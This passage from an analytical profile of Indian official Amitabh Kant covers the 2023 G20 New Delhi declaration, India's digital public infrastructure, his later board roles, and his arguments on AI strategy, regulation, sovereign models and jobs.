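Ukraine, which India had not invited, objected the same day. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Oleg Nikolenko, thanked the partners who had tried to get strong wording but said that on Russia's aggression the G20 had "nothing to be proud of". DW's *G20 communique urges 'all' to honor 'international law'* reported that he posted the text with corrections in red, one of which changed "the war in Ukraine" to "the war against Ukraine". An unofficial note from Indian government sources to reporters described the text as a "climbdown" by the G7 and the European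 Union. Lukash was pleased and said half of the G20 had refused to accept the West's account of events.

Western governments pointed to the new sentence on territory. French officials argued that it could only refer to Russia, because no other member was fighting such a war. According to ABC 17 News, the White House said the text had brought Brazil and South Africa, which had not taken sides, to support territorial integrity. Both countries had already accepted the tougher Bali declaration, which weakens that claim.

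Ukraine was right that the text had become weaker. A general rule against conquest has some value, but the Bali text had applied the rule to Russia by name and quoted a demand that it leave Ukraine. In return, the West mostly got a successful summit for India. Analysts quoted in BBC's *G20* (2023) thought that Western governments saw India as a counterweight to China and did not want its presidency to fail. Those governments were even keener to avoid failure because China had just backed the expansion of BRICS, its group with Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa.

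Kant called the result "100 percent consensus" on all issues, but the members had agreed on wording that records a disagreement. Even that was difficult to achieve, and every group of ministers had failed to do so over the previous year. Kant's decision to present the draft jointly with three other emerging economies probably helped a good deal, because a refusal would then offend four governments instead of one.

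The rest of the declaration attracted less attention. The full text had 83 paragraphs, compared with 52 in the Bali declaration, and supported tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030. It set no target for using less oil and offered no new plan for poor countries' debts.

### A seat for Africa and a name for India's digital systems

The G20 (2023) used the declaration to admit the African Union, a body of 55 countries, as a permanent member. Until then, South Africa had been the only African member and the European Union the only regional bloc. Because the G20 works by consensus, the African Union can now hold up a text as well as comment on it. In his resignation post, Kant listed its admission among the successes of India's presidency. India pushed for it, but members had largely agreed on it before the summit, so it was much easier to negotiate than the text on Ukraine.

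India also wanted the G20 to adopt an idea from its own experience, digital public infrastructure (DPI). This means shared digital systems on which governments and companies can build services. Aadhaar, India's national identity system, gives each resident a number linked to fingerprints and iris scans. A bank can use it to verify a new customer's identity in seconds, which helps people who have few documents. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets people pay a shopkeeper who uses a different bank, and each side can use whichever app it prefers. Banks and app makers compete for customers without each having to build its own network.

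In the declaration, which also has a paragraph on AI, the leaders call DPI "an evolving concept" and ask that it respect privacy and human rights. They welcome a voluntary framework for building such systems and India's plan for an online repository of them. India won recognition for the idea but no money to spread it. It had proposed an alliance to help poorer countries pay for DPI, but the leaders only "take note" of the proposal, a phrase diplomats use when they do not want to commit themselves.

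Although Kant later wrote that at NITI Aayog "we helped lay the foundations" of India's digital public infrastructure, he had little to do with its two best-known systems. The government issued the first Aadhaar numbers in 2010, and the National Payments Corporation of India launched UPI in April 2016, two months after he joined NITI Aayog.

### Two books about India abroad

Kant (2025), in *How India Scaled Mt G20*, gives an insider's account of the presidency. Phadnis calls the book "outstanding, unpretentious and honest", though she notes its adoration of Modi and that it does not explain why India had twice put off hosting the G20. Outlook Business, in a less friendly review titled *How India Scaled Mt G20*, criticises the book for giving only India's side and for crediting Modi with breaking deadlocks without explaining how. The book is most useful for the order of events and for what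 Indian negotiators thought they were doing. Its claims about other governments' motives need checking against those governments' own accounts.

With Amit Kapoor, who heads the Institute for Competitiveness in India, Kant also wrote *The Elephant Moves*, about India's changing place in the world.

### From government to company boards

Kant announced his resignation on 16 June 2025 in a LinkedIn post titled "My New Journey". He was 69 and wrote that he wanted to "embrace new opportunities" (Rediff, *Amitabh Kant resigns as G20 sherpa*, 2025). He told Business Standard that he had asked Modi about a year earlier to let him go and that he "needed a break after over four decades in government" (Saha, *G20 Sherpa Amitabh Kant steps down after 45 years of public service*). He planned to support private enterprise, startups, think tanks and universities. Some news reports in 2026 still wrongly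 call him India's G20 sherpa.

That same month, he became a senior adviser to Fairfax, a Canadian financial group with large investments in India, and in July he joined the board of IndiGo, India's largest airline, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amitabh Kant*. A speaker biography published by the travel-industry company Skift has a fuller list of his roles.

| Role | Organisation | Business |
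|---|---|---|
| Senior adviser | Fairfax | Insurance and investment |
| | Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation (SMBC) | Banking |
| | Warburg Pincus | Private equity |
| Board member | IndiGo | Airline |
| | HCLTech | Information technology |
| | Larsen & Toubro (L&T) | Engineering and construction |
| | ITC | Consumer goods |
| Chancellor | NIIT University | Higher education |

The biography misnames SMBC as "Sumitomo Mitsubishi". Several of these companies work in fields where Kant once made policy and still argues for changes. For instance, when he called in 2026 for more spending on tourism advertising abroad, he had already joined the board of an airline that would carry some of the extra visitors. His argument may still be right, but readers should know about the connection.

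### BRICS and the big powers

India hosted the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026. Two days before it opened, Kant described India as "non-Western but not anti-West" and said its interests required working with the United States, China and Russia, according to Business Today's *Amitabh Kant On Modi-Xi-Putin Meet And Why India Must Work With China* (2026). He argued in Business Today's *India cannot become $30 tn economy without US, China, Europe* (2026) that India could not become a $30 trillion economy without the United States, China and Europe. He thought BRICS was important, with nearly half the world's people and about 40 per cent of its GDP, but said India had to "steer the course very steadily" within it. The GDP figure is correct only when adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries.

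His case for working with China is mainly about energy. India imports much of its fossil fuel, and China leads in the clean technologies that could replace it, so he wants China to share technology and open its market to BRICS partners. Buying Chinese solar panels and batteries would cut India's fuel bill but leave it dependent on a rival for equipment, which is presumably why he asks for the technology too. China has little commercial reason to share it. BRICS members also disagree about what the group is for, and Chatham House expected in *The India–China reset will continue at the BRICS summit* (2026) that this dispute would continue in New Delhi.

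## How did AI enter his work, and what does he argue about it?

Kant's work on AI started at NITI Aayog around mid-2017, when he chaired a meeting on what the technology could mean for India. According to FactorDaily, a technology news site, officials then spent months discussing with universities, ministries and companies whether a country with so many poor people needed AI at all. They decided that it did, provided AI was used in areas such as healthcare, schooling and farming. In his February 2018 budget speech, the finance minister, Arun Jaitley, gave NITI Aayog the task of setting up a national AI programme, although it had no power over ministries.

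### The 2018 strategy

NITI Aayog published its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that June under the slogan #AIforAll. The strategy starts from the premise that companies put AI where it earns money, so the government has to lead where the main benefits are social. NITI Aayog chose five such sectors: healthcare, farming, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport.

In his signed introduction, Kant admitted that India was some way from regularly producing pioneering AI. He argued that it should instead use its "late-movers' advantage" by adapting technology developed elsewhere while building up its own research. India could then act as a "garage" for other developing countries, supplying them with tools that had worked in Indian conditions. This approach is cheap, but it works only while the leading countries keep sharing their technology or selling it at a reasonable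 price, and Kant has since come to doubt that they will.

NITI Aayog proposed two tiers of research centre. Centres of Research Excellence would do basic research, and International Centres of Transformational AI would work with companies to turn research into products. Each Centre of Research Excellence would have an ethics council. NITI Aayog also proposed a National AI Marketplace for buying and selling data, data labelling and finished models. A startup could, for example, buy photographs of diseased crops, pay people to label them and sell the trained model to a state's farm department. Kant wrote that the paper deliberately left out costs and execution because they needed wider consultation.

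Anna Roy, an officer of the Indian Economic Service, led the work. In the acknowledgements she credits four NITI Aayog colleagues, Arnab Kumar, Punit Shukla, Aalekh Sharan and Tanay Mahindru, with contributing to the writing, and three more, Avik Sarkar, Ashish Nayan and Kartikeya Asthana, with other input. She also thanks the consultancy Accenture for helping to produce the report. Kant chaired the first meeting, ran the organisation and put his name to the argument, so he deserves credit for backing the strategy rather than for writing it.

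For one pilot, IBM was already building a model for NITI Aayog to predict crop yields and advise farmers in ten districts. Microsoft was in talks about another, to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs.

The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, welcomed the paper but criticised much of it. Abraham, Hickok and colleagues (2018), in *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, objected most sharply to the chapter on smart cities, which suggested that the authorities use advanced surveillance and monitor social media to keep the public safe. They also disliked Kant's description of India as an "ideal test-bed", because India had no comprehensive privacy law and its citizens might become test subjects for unproven technology. That objection was a good one, because although NITI Aayog called for a data protection law in the same paper, Parliament did not pass one until 2023.

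Abraham and colleagues also wanted human involvement to be compulsory wherever AI posed serious risks to safety or rights, and "kill switches" for AI systems that move physically. They complained that NITI Aayog had left out defence, manufacturing, services and the needs of disabled people, and had not asked the public for comments. The complaint about manufacturing is weaker, because NITI Aayog had deliberately picked sectors that private companies would neglect.

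Another digital rights group, SFLC.in, made a more practical criticism in *Welcome AI!*. The group pointed out that state schools short of computers were unlikely to get intelligent tutoring systems soon, and that the paper did not explain how anyone would carry out its ambitious goals.

### Losing the programme to a ministry

Roychoudhury and Alawadhi report in *Finance ministry clears NITI Aayog's artificial intelligence proposal* that NITI Aayog wanted to carry out the plan itself and asked for 7,500 crore rupees (75 billion) over three years. They describe a "long-standing tiff" with the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) over who would run the programme. The committee that vets large spending proposals cleared 7,000 crore for NITI Aayog. MeitY had sent the same committee a rival plan for 400 crore.

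In 2019 the government set up a panel under its principal scientific adviser, K. VijayRaghavan, to sort out the overlap. *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles* (Hunt, 2019) reported that Kant, as chief executive of NITI Aayog, was to sit on the panel with the top civil servants from MeitY and the science department. A senior NITI Aayog official denied any tension. That December, 18 months after the strategy came out, the planning minister told Parliament in a written answer that the details of implementation "are being finalised" (Ministry of Planning, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2019).

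MeitY won the job of implementing the AI mission in 2020, and NITI Aayog kept a supporting role in planning. Communications Today's *MeitY to implement AI mission, while Niti Aayog will help in planning* quoted an official who said the ministry would now ask for a sum "close" to NITI Aayog's, so Kant's organisation largely got its way on the budget. Giving MeitY the job was reasonable, since ministries run programmes and NITI Aayog mostly does not, as one of its own officials conceded.

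### What survived

The money took much longer. The government launched its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 10,300 crore rupees over five years, according to *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024). That is about 2,060 crore a year, less than the 2,500 crore a year that NITI Aayog had requested in 2019, even before adjusting for inflation. The quarrel was probably not the only reason for the delay, because the pandemic began in the same period.

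Much of what the government has built since then resembles the 2018 proposals.

| NITI Aayog's plan | Nearest later equivalent |
|---|---|
| AIRAWAT, a shared cloud computing platform for AI | A supercomputer of the same name in Pune, and shared computing under the IndiaAI Mission |
| Five basic research centres and 20 applied ones | Centres of excellence in healthcare, farming, sustainable cities and education |
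| National AI Marketplace | AIKosh, a government platform with 7,541 datasets and 273 models in February 2026 |
| Ethics councils | A "safe and trustworthy AI" strand in the IndiaAI Mission |

AIRAWAT is the proposal that most clearly survived. C-DAC, a computing centre under MeitY, built the machine, which ranked 75th among the world's supercomputers in 2023. The other proposals are less clearly linked to later programmes. The four centres of excellence, which PIB, the government's press office, described in 2025, match four of the five sectors chosen in 2018, but any Indian government would probably have picked health, farming and schools. AIKosh shares data and models, while the proposed marketplace was supposed to set prices for them. The figures for AIKosh come from PIB (2026).

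NITI Aayog kept writing about AI after it lost the programme. In February 2021 it published principles for responsible AI, based partly on India's constitution, which included equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. A second paper that August discussed how the government, companies and researchers could put them into practice. The two papers discussed fairness and accountability in more depth than the 2018 strategy had. Kant was chief executive when both appeared, but that alone does not show that he shaped their content.

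### Regulation and risk

By June 2023 Kant was G20 sherpa and ChatGPT had made AI regulation an international issue. In a speech to G20 audit offices in Goa, he said that the more governments regulated, "the more we will run the challenge of stopping innovation". Infinity Compliance's *Need pro-innovation regulations for AI* reports that he wanted entrepreneurs to be free to innovate within an ethical framework based on principles. Madhyamam's *AI offers opportunities and new risks, says Indian diplomat Amitabh Kant* reports that the dangers he named were discrimination and bias, threats to privacy, fake news and risks to online safety. He also called for early warning of new risks but did not explain who would give it.

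The G20 leaders took a similar position in the New Delhi declaration three months later. In the paragraph on AI, they promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that maximises its benefits and takes its risks into account. They listed human rights, safety, bias and human oversight among the matters to address, but set no rules on them. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024), which tracks whether members keep their promises, picked out the sentence that begins "To unlock the full potential of AI", in which the leaders promise to cooperate and to keep discussing how to govern AI internationally.

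Kant had used the phrase "pro-innovation" in Goa, but this doesn't show that he drafted the paragraph. The British government had used the same phrase in the title of its AI policy paper that March, and the phrase also fit India's position. In April 2023 the Indian government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. But Mohanty and Sahu show that its policy was not consistent. In March 2024 the government told companies to get permission before releasing certain AI models, then withdrew the instruction after heavy criticism.

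Kant has since softened his view of regulation. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said well-designed guardrails could help innovation and that sensitive fields such as financial markets needed human oversight, according to Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models* (2026).

A search found nothing he has said about catastrophic risk or humans losing control of AI, though one search cannot rule out that he has discussed them. The risks he does raise are nearly all about fairness, privacy, false information and who gets the benefits, which are common priorities in India. CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) quoted analysts who thought that the spread of AI and its consequences were a more immediate concern for India than an existential threat, since India was not yet pushing the frontier.

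### AI as public infrastructure

Kant's main proposal is that India should treat AI as it treated digital identity and payments, with a shared public layer on which private companies compete. He said at the February summit that AI must be "accessible, affordable, multilingual, and accountable". He added that it is "not fit for purpose" if it does not work for people with low incomes, slow connections or no English (IANS's *AI must be designed as public infrastructure, accessible to all* (2026)).

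He has been vague about what the public layer would contain. Business Today (2026) quoted him calling for "a digital public identity in AI", which may have been a slip for "infrastructure". The layer could consist of shared computing, open datasets, a free model in Indian languages or all of these, and their costs would differ widely.

The comparison with payments also has limits. A payment system mostly needs a common set of rules, which banks can use for years at little cost per transaction. An AI model is expensive to train, costs money every time someone uses it and soon falls behind newer ones. Akash Kapur of the think tank New America and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan urged governments to learn from digital public infrastructure but not to use it as a complete blueprint for AI. Their article appeared the day before Kant spoke, according to New America's *On Building and Funding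 Public AI, Governments Must Be Tactical* (2026). Kant's four tests for AI are sensible even if the comparison fails, because a government can buy or subsidise services that meet them without owning the infrastructure.

### Does India need its own models?

Kant has changed his emphasis several times on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In October 2024 he wanted AI to improve health, learning and nutrition "in place of creating LLMs", according to NDTV's *AI Is Inevitable, Will Bring In New Kinds Of Jobs*. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek impressed him by producing a strong model despite American restrictions. He began to call for sovereign models, which India would control itself, and said, "We cannot be colonies of the USA and China" (Outlook Business' *India Can't be US, China's Colony*).

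His argument is about data as well as national pride. In *Made in India AI, for India and the world*, Kant (2025) warned that foreign companies might own AI services built with Indian data and sell them back to Indians. That December he said India urgently needed more domestic computing power and better protection for sensitive data (Lokmat Times, 2025). At the February summit he extended the argument to other developing countries, saying they should build models on their own data (Sharma, 2026, *Global South should make own AI models using local data*).

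In July 2026 he said that India did not have to build the world's biggest models or lead at every stage of the industry. "You have to be a champion of some nodes," he said in Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race*. He listed India's strengths as its AI talent, its data, its public policy and data centres running on renewable energy.

The February and July positions are compatible, since a country can build useful models without building the largest. Indian developers unveiled some at the February summit, including a 105-billion-parameter model from the startup Sarvam AI and a much smaller one from the BharatGen project that handles all 22 languages listed in India's constitution (The Sangai Express' *From Panini to the AI stack*). Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size. Such models could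 help a farmer who speaks no English, but they would do less to reduce the dependence that worries Kant, because a bank or software company that needs the most capable system may still buy it from abroad. He would need to specify which uses require an Indian model before "some nodes" could guide a budget.

### The 33 per cent claim

To show how much India gives foreign AI companies, Kant said at the February summit that India was providing ChatGPT with "33 per cent more data than the US is doing". Business Today and Outlook India's *AI Summit 2026* (2026) quoted him in almost the same words, but Outlook Business reported him as saying that India supplied nearly 33 per cent of the data used to refine the models. The direct quotations are better evidence of what he said.

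Two searches found no source for either version. Around the time of the summit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that India was ChatGPT's second-largest market, with 100 million weekly users. If the United States is the largest, Indians would have to supply considerably more data per user than Americans for Kant to be right. They may, but the user count does not show how much text they enter or how much of it OpenAI uses for training. The figure is best ignored until someone produces a source. Kant's broader point, that Indian users help to improve products they do not own, does not depend on it.

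### Will AI create more jobs than it destroys?

"No technology ever leads to lost jobs," Kant said at the summit, according to Outlook India. He argued that technology creates different kinds of jobs, such as data scientist and machine learning specialist. In July he repeated that earlier technological revolutions had created new industries, and called for schools and colleges to teach AI much earlier.

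Taken literally, the claim is wrong, and the strategy he signed in 2018 was more careful. In it, NITI Aayog expected automation to make part of the workforce redundant and suggested that many of those workers could label data. Forecasts of new jobs from that time have also proved too optimistic. Roy told FactorDaily of an industry estimate that 46 per cent of Indian workers would be in entirely new kinds of job by 2022. In 2024, Kant put the share still working in farming at nearly 45 per cent.

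His examples are hard to apply to India's many call centre workers. Chatbots can do some of their work, but few of these workers are likely to become data scientists.

Kant may still be right that AI will create more jobs than it removes overall. But that would help the people who lose their jobs only if they could do the new ones. Kant, who sits on the board of the IT company HCLTech, recognises part of this problem, and warned at the same summit that AI could produce a very unequal society.

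### Pitroda's criticism

Sam Pitroda, a telecoms engineer and senior figure in the opposition Congress party, is much more critical of India's progress. "India is in a bad position in AI," he said in August 2026, although individual Indians were doing well in the field. He complained that India had no AI policy or direction and had not used AI in government (Jha, 2026, *India in bad position on AI*). He wanted a national project to use AI on the huge backlog of court cases, and more work on schools, healthcare and farming.

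Kant had predicted in February that India would be among the leading AI powers because of its talent and data (Lokmat Times' *India will be one of top-most AI powers* (2026)). Pitroda was describing the present, so both could be right. Pitroda has the better case about the present, at least at the frontier. ISAS (2026), a South Asia research institute in Singapore, identifies the United States and China as the leaders in building LLMs. India ranked sixth for venture capital investment in AI in 2024, according to a report that Kant helped to launch.

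Pitroda was wrong to say that India had no policy. India had had a national strategy since 2018 and a funded programme since 2024. The strategy already covered schools, healthcare and farming, three of the four uses he wanted. It also included his idea that products made for India's problems would suit other developing countries. A complaint about results would be stronger. AIKosh had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads by December 2025, but these figures don't measure whether patients, pupils or farmers are better off.
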